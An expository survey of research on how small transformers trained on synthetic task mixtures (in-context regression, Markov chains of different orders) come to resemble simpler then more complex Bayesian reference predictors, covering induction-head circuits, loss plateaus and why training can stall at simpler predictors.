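# The order in which transformers learn task families from synthetic task mixtures

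## How an order of learning is defined and measured

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts what comes next; large language models are transformers that learn from text. Text makes it hard to study how training unfolds, because nobody can list all its patterns or say how often each occurs. So researchers also train small transformers on artificial sequences whose rules they choose. When those sequences follow several kinds of rule, the network usually becomes good at one kind before the next, and during training its outputs often match those of a predictor that assumes a simpler process generated the sequences. Researchers disagree about what sets the order. It might depend on how simple each kind of rule is, how often it appears in the training data, or how much of the training error it accounts for.

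### In-context learning and task mixtures

In-context learning means inferring a rule from examples in the input while the network's weights stay fixed. For example, a network given 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 → should answer 12, because the rule is to multiply by three. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, using functions they could control. For each training sequence, they drew a new vector w of 20 random weights and some random inputs x, and they trained a 12-layer transformer to predict each output w·x from the input-output pairs before it. After training, the network's squared error (divided by the number of dimensions) was 0.02 with 20 examples in the input and 0.0006 with 40. Stored answers can't explain this, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million weight vectors in the training data would have left an error of about 0.2.

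One particular w is a task, and all linear functions together are a task family. Now add a second family to the data, multiples of the square, so that some other sequence runs 1 → 3, 2 → 12, 4 → and calls for 48. Both sequences open with the same pair, and only the next pair gives the family away. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, set up such task mixtures formally. For every sequence they pick a family k with probability $\pi_k$, then a function from that family, then the inputs. The training loss is a sum over families, weighted by frequency:

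$$L(\theta)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\ell_k(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and $\ell_k$ for its average error on sequences from family k. Reducing $\ell_k$ by 0.1 lowers L by 0.05 if family k makes up half the data, and by 0.001 if it makes up 1%.

No network can bring $\ell_k$ to zero when the examples don't determine the answer, as after 1 → 3. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a standard identity for squared error to split the loss into two parts. Training can remove the first, the network's distance from the best possible predictor, but not the second, the uncertainty that remains about the task. The reducible loss of a family is the first part times the family's frequency, $\pi_k(\ell_k(\theta)-\ell_k^*)$, where $\ell_k^*$ is the error of the best possible predictor on that family.

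### Reference predictors and distances

Which predictor is best depends on the tasks one expects. A prior is a probability distribution over tasks before any examples come in. Bayes' rule updates it with the examples, and for squared error the best prediction is the average answer under the updated distribution. Each prior therefore has its own optimal predictor, often with an explicit formula, and researchers can run that formula on the same inputs as the network. This is a reference predictor. If w comes from a standard normal distribution and the outputs carry noise of variance σ², for instance, the formula is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights):

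$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

with the example inputs in X and their outputs in y. If w always comes from one finite list, the optimal predictor instead averages the vectors on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compare their networks with both, the general predictor (ridge) and the specialised one (the list).

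For a mixture, the optimal prediction is a weighted average over families:

$$\hat y=\sum_k \beta_k\,\hat y_k,\qquad \beta_k\propto \pi_k\,p_k(\text{examples})$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the best prediction for someone who already knows the family, and $p_k$ says how probable the examples are under it. Panwar and colleagues checked this on two linear families that differed in one weight, fixed at 3 in one family and −3 in the other. The finished transformer's errors were almost exactly those of the formula. So in cases like this the end point of training is known, and the order of learning concerns the way there.

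With discrete tokens, the formulas are based on counts. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) trains transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the bigram predictor gives token j after token i the probability $(c_{ij}+1)/(N_i+k)$. Here $c_{ij}$ is how often j has followed i so far, $N_i$ is how often any token has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. The unigram predictor counts only single tokens, which would be correct if the tokens were independent.

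After the sequence A B A B A B A, with one added to each count as above, the unigram predictor gives B a probability of 4/9 as the next token, and the bigram predictor gives it 4/5. A checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) might give B a probability of 1/2. Researchers usually measure its distance from a reference predictor with the KL divergence, $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$, where p is the network's probabilities and q is the reference's. The divergence is zero when the two agree. Here it is 0.006 for the unigram predictor and 0.22 for the bigram predictor, so on this input the checkpoint behaves like a unigram predictor. Researchers average the divergence over many sequences and repeat this for every checkpoint. For numerical outputs, they instead average the squared difference between the two predictions.

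With two reference predictors in play, a single number is convenient. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compute

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

for a network h, a general predictor G and a specialised predictor M, where d is either a symmetrised KL divergence or the Euclidean distance between outputs (the square root of the summed squared differences). The value is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M. But a network equally far from both scores 0.5 whether it lies between them or nowhere near either, so the absolute distances have to go alongside (Wurgaft and colleagues report them too).

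A small distance means that the network's outputs are close to the formula's on the test inputs, but doesn't establish that the network computes the formula. On some inputs, the distance can't distinguish between two formulas. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, point out that the general and specialised predictors converge as examples accumulate, and differ most when there are no more examples than dimensions, so averaging over long inputs obscures the difference. Some experiments add a more direct test. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes shuffling the tokens of a sequence and measuring how much the network's output changes, because a predictor that only counts single tokens gives the same output regardless of their order. Edelman and colleagues also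 inspected which earlier tokens the network attends to.

### What "order" refers to

Researchers use "order" for at least three different observations. One is that the error $\ell_k$ falls early in training for one family in a mixture and late for another. Observing this requires a separate error curve for each family.

Another order of learning occurs within a single family. Edelman and colleagues trained a network only on sequences from first-order Markov chains. Its outputs first came close to those of the unigram predictor and then, after a plateau (a stretch in which the loss hardly falls), matched those of the bigram predictor. Since there is only one family, differences in frequency between families can't explain this order.

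The remaining usage describes a finished network rather than the course of training. When the network reads a few examples that fit several hypotheses, its output leans towards the simplest. Panwar and colleagues looked for this with functions built from sine and cosine waves of frequencies 1 to 10. A network whose training functions all contained the full range showed no lean towards any frequency. A network trained on a mixture of ten families, the first with frequency 1 only, the next with 1 and 2, and so on, did lean towards low frequencies when it had few examples. In that mixture, however, frequency 1 occurs in all ten families and frequency 10 in just one, and when Panwar and colleagues skewed the data towards high frequencies, the lean reversed. The weights $\beta_k$ in the mixture formula already imply both leans, whatever happened during training. A simplicity preference in a finished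 network is therefore poor evidence that it learned simple things first. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) includes both kinds of measurement, comparing finished networks with reference predictors and also reporting how many training steps they took to acquire higher-order statistics.

An order can also be defined by network size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) train networks of different widths until the loss stops improving and examine which features each network retains. They expect a single network to learn features in the same order during training, but that needs separate evidence.

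### Simplicity, frequency and reducible loss

There are three competing explanations for the first two observations. The first is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simpler rules earlier. The second is frequency bias, a tendency to learn patterns earlier if they occur more often in the training data. The third is that transformers learn task families with more reducible loss earlier, because training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the total loss fastest.

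In natural data, the effects of simplicity and frequency are hard to separate. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that models are biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns just happen to be more common in the world or in the data people collect. With an artificial mixture, the experimenter can make the simple family rare and see whether the model still learns it first.

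"Simple" itself has several meanings in this work:

- Fewer statistics of the context. With three tokens, a unigram predictor keeps 3 counts and a bigram predictor 9.
- Lower degree or lower frequency of the function, so linear before quadratic and slow waves before fast ones. The second of these tendencies goes by the name of spectral bias. (A relative is low sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the input rarely change the output.)
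- Fewer directions. Huang and colleagues call a regression task more complex if its target spreads over many input directions instead of a handful.
- A shorter description. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work in which transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, in a small programming language called RASP. Carroll and colleagues estimate complexity from the weights, with a quantity called the local learning coefficient, which is larger the more precisely the weights must sit for the loss to stay low.
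- Fewer examples needed. Ten noiseless examples determine a linear function of ten inputs. Least squares over all 55 squares and pairwise products of those inputs takes 55.

Measures of simplicity can disagree. A specialised predictor for two known tasks needs very few examples to choose between them, while ridge regression needs about as many examples as there are dimensions. But for a list of ten thousand tasks, the specialised predictor has to store ten thousand vectors, while ridge regression stores none. Which predictor is simpler depends on the length of the list and the measure used, so a claim of simplicity bias means little unless the measure is specified.

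Ranking task families by simplicity, frequency or reducible loss can give different orders, even in a mixture of two families. Suppose family A makes up 30% of the sequences, and its outputs are a single linear term with variance 1. Family B makes up the other 70%, and its outputs are a sum of ten equally large products of two inputs, with total variance 0.25. Because all outputs average zero, a network that always answers zero has an error on each family equal to that family's variance. Nearly all of this error is reducible if the sequences are long and free of noise.

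| Criterion | Family A | Family B | Predicted first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree of the function | 1 | 2 | A |
| Share of sequences | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Reducible loss | 0.30 | 0.175 | A |
| Reducible loss, B's outputs doubled | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| The same, per term | 0.30 | 0.07 | A |

Doubling B's outputs quadruples their variance, which reverses the order predicted by reducible loss, even though B's degree and frequency stay the same. Comparing individual terms instead restores the original prediction, because B's large total is split among ten small terms. Huang and colleagues use this finer level of comparison and rank single features by utility, which is a task's frequency times the variance that the feature explains.

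### How measurement can create or hide an order

Saying that a family has been learned by a given step requires a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard example of a score that rises smoothly as $a\log s+b$ with scale $s$ but jumps from 0 to 1 when a pass mark is applied. The choice of cutoff can also reverse an order. Suppose the error on family A drops to 40% of its starting value by step 1,000, then falls slowly to 10% at step 20,000, while the error on family B stays flat until step 5,000, then falls to 5% within a few hundred steps. A is learned first if the cutoff is 50% of the starting error, but B is learned first if it is 10%. Comparing whole error curves avoids this problem, but jumps can remain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on multiple-choice tests with the probability of the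 correct answer, which is continuous, and still found a tipping point.

Normalisation matters for similar reasons. In the table's original mixture, the raw error on family B starts at 0.25, so with a raw cutoff of 0.3, B would count as learned before training begins. Huang and colleagues divide each task's error by that of a predictor that always outputs the mean, which puts every task on the same scale. This changes only how one reads the curves, whereas rescaling the outputs in the training data changes the loss that the network trains on and may change the order itself. Panwar and colleagues rescaled the outputs for their mixture of wave functions, and note that this rescaling can affect results on a mixture.

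The total loss L is a poor measure of learning order, because a model can go from useless to perfect on a family that makes up 1% of the data while L barely changes. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding of this kind in language models, where the total loss curve was smooth and abrupt gains on particular skills became visible only after the researchers split the loss by type of sample.

The measured order also depends on which checkpoints are saved. If a researcher saves the network every 10,000 steps, two families that it learns at steps 400 and 2,000 will seem to appear at the same time. Carroll and colleagues save at both evenly and logarithmically spaced steps, which samples the early phase densely and still covers the late one. Sparse checkpoints can also miss a temporary resemblance to a known method. Raventós and colleagues find the step at which a network's predictions are closest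 to ridge regression, and in some of their runs it comes well before the end of training, so the final checkpoint alone would not show the resemblance.

The training schedule can also impose an order. To save computation, Garg and colleagues start with functions that depend on only a few of the inputs and gradually increase the complexity. Panwar and colleagues do the same in most of their experiments. If a model learns simple functions first in such a run, the schedule alone may explain the order. For their mixtures of products of inputs, Panwar and colleagues dropped the schedule and kept the dimension and sequence length fixed.

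## Markov chains: token counts before token-pair counts

Edelman and colleagues' networks resemble the unigram predictor before the bigram predictor. Neither differences between task families nor a training schedule can explain this order, because the training data contain only one family, first-order Markov chains, and the mix of easy and hard chains stays the same throughout.

### The task and its three phases

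Edelman and colleagues draw a new matrix of transition probabilities for every sequence, with one row for each current token. The rows come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1, which makes every possible row equally likely. With two tokens, this means drawing the probability a that a 1 follows a 1 and the probability b that a 2 follows a 2, each uniformly between 0 and 1. Each sequence is 100 tokens long, and most experiments use a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Unless the chains come from a finite set, the network never sees the same chain twice, so it can't rely on memorising them and has to estimate the probabilities from the context.

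Single-token counts are useful here because most chains produce one token more often than the other. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, five sixths of the tokens are 1s in the long run. After a long context, the unigram predictor therefore gives 1 a probability of about 5/6, but the correct probability is 0.9 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 2. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next. For two tokens and very long contexts, the average loss over all chains is 0.69 for a predictor that always gives each token a probability of 1/2, 0.56 for the unigram predictor and 0.48 for the bigram predictor. Single-token counts alone therefore provide about three fifths of the possible improvement.

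The network has two attention layers and no other hidden layers. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the tokens and how far back they are. Training lowers the cross-entropy at every position. For testing, Edelman and colleagues take the prediction after the last token and measure its KL divergence from the true transition probabilities, a uniform prediction, and the unigram and bigram predictors.

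The test loss falls quickly at first, stays near the unigram predictor's loss for a long time, and then falls again to near the best possible value. Before the first drop, the network's outputs are close to uniform. After it, they are closer to both counting predictors than before, and closest to the unigram one. Around the second drop, their divergence from the bigram predictor shrinks while their divergence from the unigram predictor grows.

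The unigram stage lowers the loss on average because lopsided chains are common, but it makes predictions worse for chains that tend to alternate. After the context 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, the unigram predictor gives token 2 a probability of 4/9, and the bigram predictor gives it 4/5. A network that matched each reference predictor in turn would start at 1/2, fall to 4/9, and then rise to 4/5.

Ten runs with different random seeds all went through the same stages, but the timing of the drops varied. With more than three tokens, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen the sequences to 200 to see a unigram phase. The shorter sequences also produced a plateau before the final drop, so a plateau can occur without a clear unigram phase.

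These runs do not separate the competing explanations of the order. A simplicity bias measured by the number of counts a predictor keeps would put the unigram predictor first, because it keeps fewer. Ranking whole predictors by reducible loss would put the bigram predictor first, because it removes more loss in total (0.21 against 0.13 in the two-token calculation). But if pair counts are credited only with the loss they remove after single-token counts are learned, their share is 0.08 against 0.13 for single-token counts, which matches the observed order.

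### The two-layer circuit

Networks with one attention layer never progress beyond the unigram predictor. Edelman and colleagues trained some of them eight times longer, with and without MLPs and with two kinds of positional encoding, and saw no notable gain. A single layer can weight an earlier token by its identity and distance, but counting pairs also requires knowing which token came just before that one, which takes a separate step.

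With two layers, the first one can do the fetching. Each position attends to the position before it and stores a copy of the token there alongside its own. In the second layer, the last position attends to all positions whose stored copy equals the current token, and averages the tokens it finds there. In the context 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, the current token is 1, and positions 2, 4 and 6 have a stored 1. All three hold a 2, so the average points entirely to 2. (The formula's 4/5 is more cautious because it adds one to every count, and the difference fades as the context grows.)

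Researchers had already found a similar circuit in language models, the induction head, which looks up the last occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. Edelman and colleagues call theirs a statistical induction head because it uses all occurrences and so produces probabilities. To check that their networks contain it, they plotted the attention weights at several points in training. Early on, both layers spread their attention evenly over the context. By the end, the first layer attends to the previous token and the second to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, as in the construction.

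When each token depends on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer and contexts of 200 tokens progresses from uniform to unigram, bigram and then trigram predictions, with plateaus in between. Networks with one head per layer did no better than the bigram predictor, but this may be a failure of training rather than a limit on what such networks can compute. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can represent the counting predictor for a chain of any order, though its architecture differs from Edelman and colleagues' attention-only one. Its proof that gradient descent finds such a circuit covers only first-order chains and a reduced version of the network.

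### Two gradient steps in a smaller model

To analyse the order mathematically, Edelman and colleagues reduce the transformer to a vector v and a matrix W. The vector replaces the first layer: $v_1$ is the weight on a position's own token, $v_2$ the weight on the token one back, and so on. The matrix replaces the second layer, and its entry $W_{ml}$ says how much a token l found in this way counts when the current token is m. The score for token i as the successor of position p is

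$$f_{p,i}=\sum_{s\le p}\mathbf 1[x_s=i]\;\sum_{j\le s}v_j\,W_{x_p,\,x_{s-j+1}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position s, and the indicator equals 1 if that token is i and 0 otherwise. If $v_2$ is 1, the rest of v is zero and W is the identity matrix, this score is the bigram count. If instead $v_1$ is the only non-zero weight and all entries of W are 1, it is the unigram count.

The table uses the context 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 again. It shows what each of the first four weights multiplies when W is all ones and when W is the identity matrix.

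| Weight | Token it looks at | W all ones: count for 1, for 2 | W identity: count for 1, for 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $v_1$ | the position's own | 4, 3 | 4, 0 |
| $v_2$ | one back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| $v_3$ | two back | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| $v_4$ | three back | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |

Training starts with the same small value c in every entry of v and the same small value in every entry of W. As long as W is uniform, each $v_j$ multiplies a plain count of the tokens from position j onwards, so the different distances carry almost the same information. After one gradient step on sequences of length t, the leading part of the change in $v_j$ is proportional to

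$$\frac{(t-j+1)(t-j+2)}{2}\,D,\qquad D=\mathbb E[\pi_1^2+\pi_2^2]-\tfrac12\approx 0.11$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the long-run shares of the two tokens. For 100 tokens, the first factor is 5,050 for $v_1$ and 4,950 for $v_2$. So $v_1$ grows most, simply because it covers the most positions, and nothing singles out the previous token. The factor D measures how much more often two distant tokens of a sequence agree than they would by chance, which is exactly what a unigram predictor exploits.

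The same step already moves W in a useful direction, increasing its diagonal entries about four times as much as the others. In a chain where 1 is common, the current token, the earlier tokens and the next token all tend to be 1, so raising the weight on earlier tokens that match the current one improves the prediction more than raising the weight on those that differ. But if the learning rate or the initial values of v keep the change in W small, W stays nearly uniform while $v_1$ leads, which is close to the unigram setting.

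Once W has a clear diagonal, the weights in v are no longer interchangeable. Each $v_j$ now mostly counts tokens that appear j − 1 places after an earlier occurrence of the current token, as the last column of the table shows, so $v_2$ mostly counts the tokens that directly followed it. In the second gradient step, the diagonal adds a term whose leading coefficient is about 0.125 for $v_2$ and 0.102 for $v_1$, so on long sequences $v_2$ overtakes the other weights. The first layer thus receives a signal to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to compare tokens.

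The calculation also predicts that $v_4$ grows along with $v_2$, although the final solution doesn't need it. In the alternating context of the table, looking one or three tokens back correctly points to 2, while looking two back wrongly points to 1. In a chain that tends to repeat its tokens, all three distances point to the right answer. Odd distances therefore help in both kinds of chain, but even distances help only in the repeating kind. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in the first layer of the full transformer shortly before its second drop in loss, which is the best evidence that the small model captures something about the large one.

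The lemma matches the experiments less closely in other respects. It covers two tokens and a margin loss, with the margin set so large that the loss is linear in the scores, whereas the experiments use cross-entropy. The small model also spends much less time near the unigram solution, if any, even though it can represent that solution. This may be because, for 100 tokens, the formulas' leading terms make the first change in the diagonal of W more than ten times the change in $v_1$, so W doesn't stay uniform for long. Edelman and colleagues believe that a similar mechanism causes the long plateau in the transformer, but they haven't proved it, and they describe the evidence that the transformer's second layer learns first as less clear.

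They do prove that two steps can be enough to reach the bigram solution if the second step uses different data, namely chains with a = b close to 1/2, together with weight decay. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which step needs the larger learning rate. The proof uses a rate of order 1/t² for the first step and 1/t for the second, so the second phase should be the slow one when training uses a single rate throughout, as in the experiments.

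### Removing the unigram signal

The calculation leaves open whether the unigram stage speeds up or slows down the learning of the bigram solution. To find out, Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that single-token counts carried more or less information, and tested all the networks on the original distribution. With two tokens, they drew one of the two repeat probabilities uniformly and the other within 0.2 of a target. At one end of the range, the target equals the first probability. Both tokens are then about equally likely to repeat, so they occur about equally often, and the unigram predictor does hardly better than guessing 1/2. At the other end, the target is one minus the first probability. The next token then barely depends on the current one, and the unigram predictor is nearly optimal. (This reads b as the probability that a 2 repeats, as the proofs do; the matrix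 printed with the recipe has its second row reversed, which would swap the two ends.)

Networks trained on chains without a unigram signal learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even though the test used the original chains, where unigram counts do help. This agrees with the calculation for the small model. If a = b, both tokens have a long-run share of 1/2, so D is zero and the strong initial growth of $v_1$ disappears.

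This suggests that the simple solution slows the learning of the final one. Edelman and colleagues write in their preprint that it "may delay" the final solution, but they drop the "may" in their workshop abstract. They contrast their result with theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues, in which simple partial solutions speed up learning.

Setting a = b removes the single-token solution, but it also more than doubles the part of the loss that only pair counts can remove. In the original two-token chains, pair counts lower the loss by about 0.08 beyond what single-token counts achieve. When a = b, single-token counts don't lower the loss at all, and the bigram predictor lowers it from 0.69 to 0.50. Training may be faster because there is no simpler solution to stop at, because the signal for pairs is stronger, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the unigram signal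 while holding the contribution of pair counts fixed.

The small model's first step doesn't settle the question either, because unequal token frequencies have two effects on it. They increase $v_1$, which favours the unigram solution, but they also cause most of the growth on the diagonal of W, which the first layer needs to find the previous token. When the frequencies are equal, this growth falls from order t² to order t, though the estimated coefficient is infinite, so the formula doesn't give the actual size. But the off-diagonal entries don't grow at all, so the push towards comparing tokens is cleaner.

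Another possibility is that the plateau mostly reflects the time a network needs to learn where to attend. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, intervened on attention directly in a task without Markov chains. The network reads 16 numbers, copies the first one and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It soon learns the copying, while the loss on the sums stays high. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly moves, but the share of attention on the relevant positions rises steadily. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 from the start of training made the network learn the task sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the network take much longer. Starting with the attention weights and embeddings of a trained network nearly removed the plateau, but starting with a trained MLP did not.

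These results fit the two-layer analysis, where the loss also can't fall far until the first layer attends to the right position. They don't show whether an early partial solution slows the first layer's learning. In Gopalani and Hu's task, the partial solution applies to one particular output, whereas the unigram predictor gives a mediocre answer for every prediction the network has to make.

### Why training can stall at a simpler predictor

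If simpler predictors do slow training, the shape of the loss might show how. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) look for stationary points of the loss, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that starts there doesn't move. They study chains in which each token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, and k-gram predictors, which use only the previous k − 1. The unigram predictor has k = 1 and the bigram predictor k = 2. Their main result is that k-gram predictors with k below n are almost stationary points.

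The argument begins with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If q is the network's probability distribution for the next token and p the true one,

$$\nabla L=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\nabla \ln q_i\Big]$$

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is how a small change in the weights would alter the prediction. The gradient is zero if the two are uncorrelated across contexts, even when the errors are large. According to Varre and colleagues, this happens if the effect of small weight changes depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, and the network's prediction is the correct probability given those same tokens.

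For example, in one second-order chain on two tokens, a 1 follows the pair 1 1 with probability 0.8 and the pair 2 1 with probability 0.2. In the long run, half of all 1s follow a 1 and half follow a 2, so the bigram predictor gives another 1 a probability of 0.5 after every 1. This is 0.3 too low after 1 1 and 0.3 too high after 2 1. A weight change that raises the probability by the same small amount in both cases lowers the loss after 1 1 as much as it raises the loss after 2 1, so the overall loss stays the same to first order.

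The network could improve by treating the two cases differently, but this requires a first-layer head to copy the token two back and the second layer to use that copy in its comparison. In Varre and colleagues' construction of the bigram predictor, the spare head's output and the second-layer weights that would use it are both zero. Changing only one of them doesn't affect the network's output, just as xy stays at zero if x is zero and only y changes. The gradient for both is therefore zero, although changing them together would lower the loss.

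For a finite network and a finite context, the condition holds only approximately. The construction multiplies certain attention weights by a constant c, and a larger c concentrates the attention more sharply on the matching positions. For contexts of length T, the size of the gradient at the k-gram predictor is, up to constant factors,

$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\,\|p^{(k)}-\hat p_k\|^2\;+\;T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}$$

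Here $p^{(k)}$ is the true probability given the last k − 1 tokens, and $\hat p_k$ is the estimate from counts. The left-hand term comes from sampling error in the counts and shrinks with longer contexts. The right-hand term comes from attention to positions that don't match and shrinks with larger weights. If c grows in proportion to T, both terms vanish. Varre and colleagues state that the sampling error falls exponentially in T. The mean squared error of a frequency normally falls only as 1/T, but the conclusion still holds at that rate.

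Their theorem applies to a simplified transformer that keeps the outputs of different heads separate, computes attention in its first layer from positions alone, and has a fixed value matrix in its second layer. They sketch an extension to more ordinary architectures. They also point out that many different weight settings can implement the same k-gram predictor. For the bigram predictor, for instance, one head may copy the previous token while the others output nothing, or all the heads may copy it.

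Varre and colleagues trained a simplified transformer, with two heads in the first layer, on second-order chains with five tokens and contexts of length 32. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the network behaved like a bigram predictor. By the end, one head had shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the network behaved like a trigram predictor. In a run with third-order chains, the plateaus in the test loss matched the losses of successive k-gram predictors. An ordinary attention-only transformer went through similar stages, although in some runs only one head attended to the previous token by the second plateau.

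The experiments are far from the limit in which the theorem holds exactly. With five tokens there are 25 possible pairs, so a context of 32 tokens contains each pair only about once, which makes trigram counts very noisy. The plateaus appear anyway, which suggests that they don't depend on long contexts. Varre and colleagues also measured the gradient during training and found that it stayed small on the plateaus and spiked between them. This agrees with the theory but supports it only weakly, because one would usually expect small gradients while the loss is barely changing.

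### Which stalling points training visits

Training need not pass through a stationary point. For example, Edelman and colleagues' small model can represent the unigram predictor, but its training barely pauses there. The theorem also doesn't establish how long training stays near such a point or in which direction it leaves. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature or the randomness of the training batches eventually moves the network away, but they analyse only the gradient at fixed points, not the training dynamics.

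The theory allows more places for training to stall than the experiments show. Under some extra assumptions, such as a fixed context length, a predictor that uses only the token two back is also near-stationary. It keeps as many counts as the ordinary bigram predictor. The previous token is also no more important than the token two back in these chains, because the prior over transition probabilities treats all positions in the history alike. But in five runs with different seeds, no head attended to the token two back before some head had attended to the previous one.

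Varre and colleagues conjecture that this preference comes from the architecture. Neither the number of counts nor the information in the data explains it. To match on the current token, the network only has to fetch the predecessor of each earlier token and compare it with the current token, which is already available to the second layer. To match on the previous token instead, the network must fetch that token at the current position as well as the token two back from each earlier position. If so, the learning order would depend on how complex a circuit each predictor needs in this kind of network, which is another measure of simplicity.

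When Varre and colleagues added MLP layers, the network skipped the bigram stage. They saw only one intermediate plateau, at the level of the unigram predictor, after which a single head attended to both of the previous two tokens. The task was still to predict second-order chains, so a network does not have to pass through the bigram stage to reach the trigram predictor.

The training setup can also remove these learning stages. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer with MLP and normalisation reaches a generalised induction head on such chains. But Varre and colleagues note that the proof trains the network in three separate phases and starts with different heads already attending to different tokens. The heads therefore don't have to differentiate during training, and the simpler predictors no longer delay learning.

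Explaining the usual order therefore requires following the heads as they separate. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies this in multi-head softmax attention, using data in which some past positions matter more than others. It analyzes saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training moves from near one stationary point to near the next, and argues that the analysis must cover the attention and value weights of several heads at once. Training the network in stages with some weights frozen would hide the interactions between heads. However, the paper's data have a built-in ranking of positions, whereas in Varre and colleagues' chains the network learned to use the previous token first without such a ranking.

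## Mixtures of Markov chains with different structure

When all the training sequences come from first-order chains, the network learns single-token counts before pair counts, as Edelman and colleagues found. Adding third-order chains, in which each token depends on the previous three, lets the experimenter vary how often each family occurs. It also creates an ambiguity, because every first-order chain is a third-order chain in which the two older tokens make no difference. A network that always used third-order statistics could still learn to predict a first-order chain, but it would need a much longer sequence to do so.

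### What the finished network uses

Deora and colleagues, in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained a six-layer transformer on equal shares of first-order and third-order chains. Each sequence had 300 tokens from a vocabulary of three and used new transition probabilities. They tested the network on unseen chains and compared its last prediction with those of several counting predictors. Its predictions were closest to the bigram predictor on first-order sequences and to the tetragram predictor, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last three tokens, on third-order sequences. Similarly, the predictions of a two-layer network trained on first- and second-order chains were closest to bigram counts on first-order sequences and trigram counts on second-order sequences.

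As a control, they trained the same architecture on third-order chains only. Given first-order sequences, this network kept using third-order statistics rather than pair counts. So the architecture alone doesn't produce the preference for the simpler fit, and the training data have to include simple chains.

A network trained on first- and third-order chains also generalized poorly to orders it wasn't trained on. On fourth-order chains it used tetragram counts. On second-order chains its outputs were about equally far from the trigram and tetragram predictors.

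### The penalty on extra parameters

The weights in the formula for the optimal prediction on a mixture explain this choice. Besides a family's training frequency, they depend on its marginal likelihood, the average probability of the observed sequence over all chains in the family. A family with more free parameters spreads its probability over more kinds of sequence, so it gives less to each one. For long sequences, Deora and colleagues use a standard approximation:

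$$\ln p(x\mid s)\approx \ln \hat p_s(x)-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\ln T$$

Here s is the order of the chain, V the number of different tokens and T the length of the sequence. $\hat p_s(x)$ is the probability of the sequence under the best-fitting chain of order s, and $V^s(V-1)$ is the number of free parameters.

With two tokens, a first-order chain has 2 free parameters and a third-order chain has 8. At 400 tokens, the extra penalty on the third-order family is 3 × ln 400, or about 18 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If both families fit equally well, the first-order one is favoured by more than ten million to one. But if the next token also depends on the older tokens, the third-order fit improves in proportion to the number of tokens T, while the penalty grows only with ln T. At 400 tokens, an average gain of 0.045 nats per token cancels the penalty.

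The approximation overstates the extra penalty at this length because it treats each row of transition probabilities as if it were estimated from all 400 tokens, when the eight rows get only about 50 each. Using each row's own count reduces the extra penalty to about 10 nats. The best third-order chain also fits some of the noise, which typically improves its log-likelihood by half a nat per extra parameter, or 3 nats here. That leaves about 7 nats, which is still odds of more than a thousand to one. With three tokens and 300-token sequences, as in the experiment, the two families have 6 and 54 parameters. The approximation then gives an extra penalty of 137 nats, which the same two corrections reduce to about 27.

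Training frequency has little influence on this choice. If first-order chains made up only 10% of the data, the log-odds would shift against them by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. A fully trained network can therefore assign higher odds to the simpler family even when that family is rare.

The formula describes selection at inference, since T counts the tokens in the input rather than training steps. It would be the same if the network had learned the third-order family first. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) likewise attribute the preference to the prior over chains rather than to the architecture, but they add that the architecture may have its own preference wherever a network departs from the optimal prediction.

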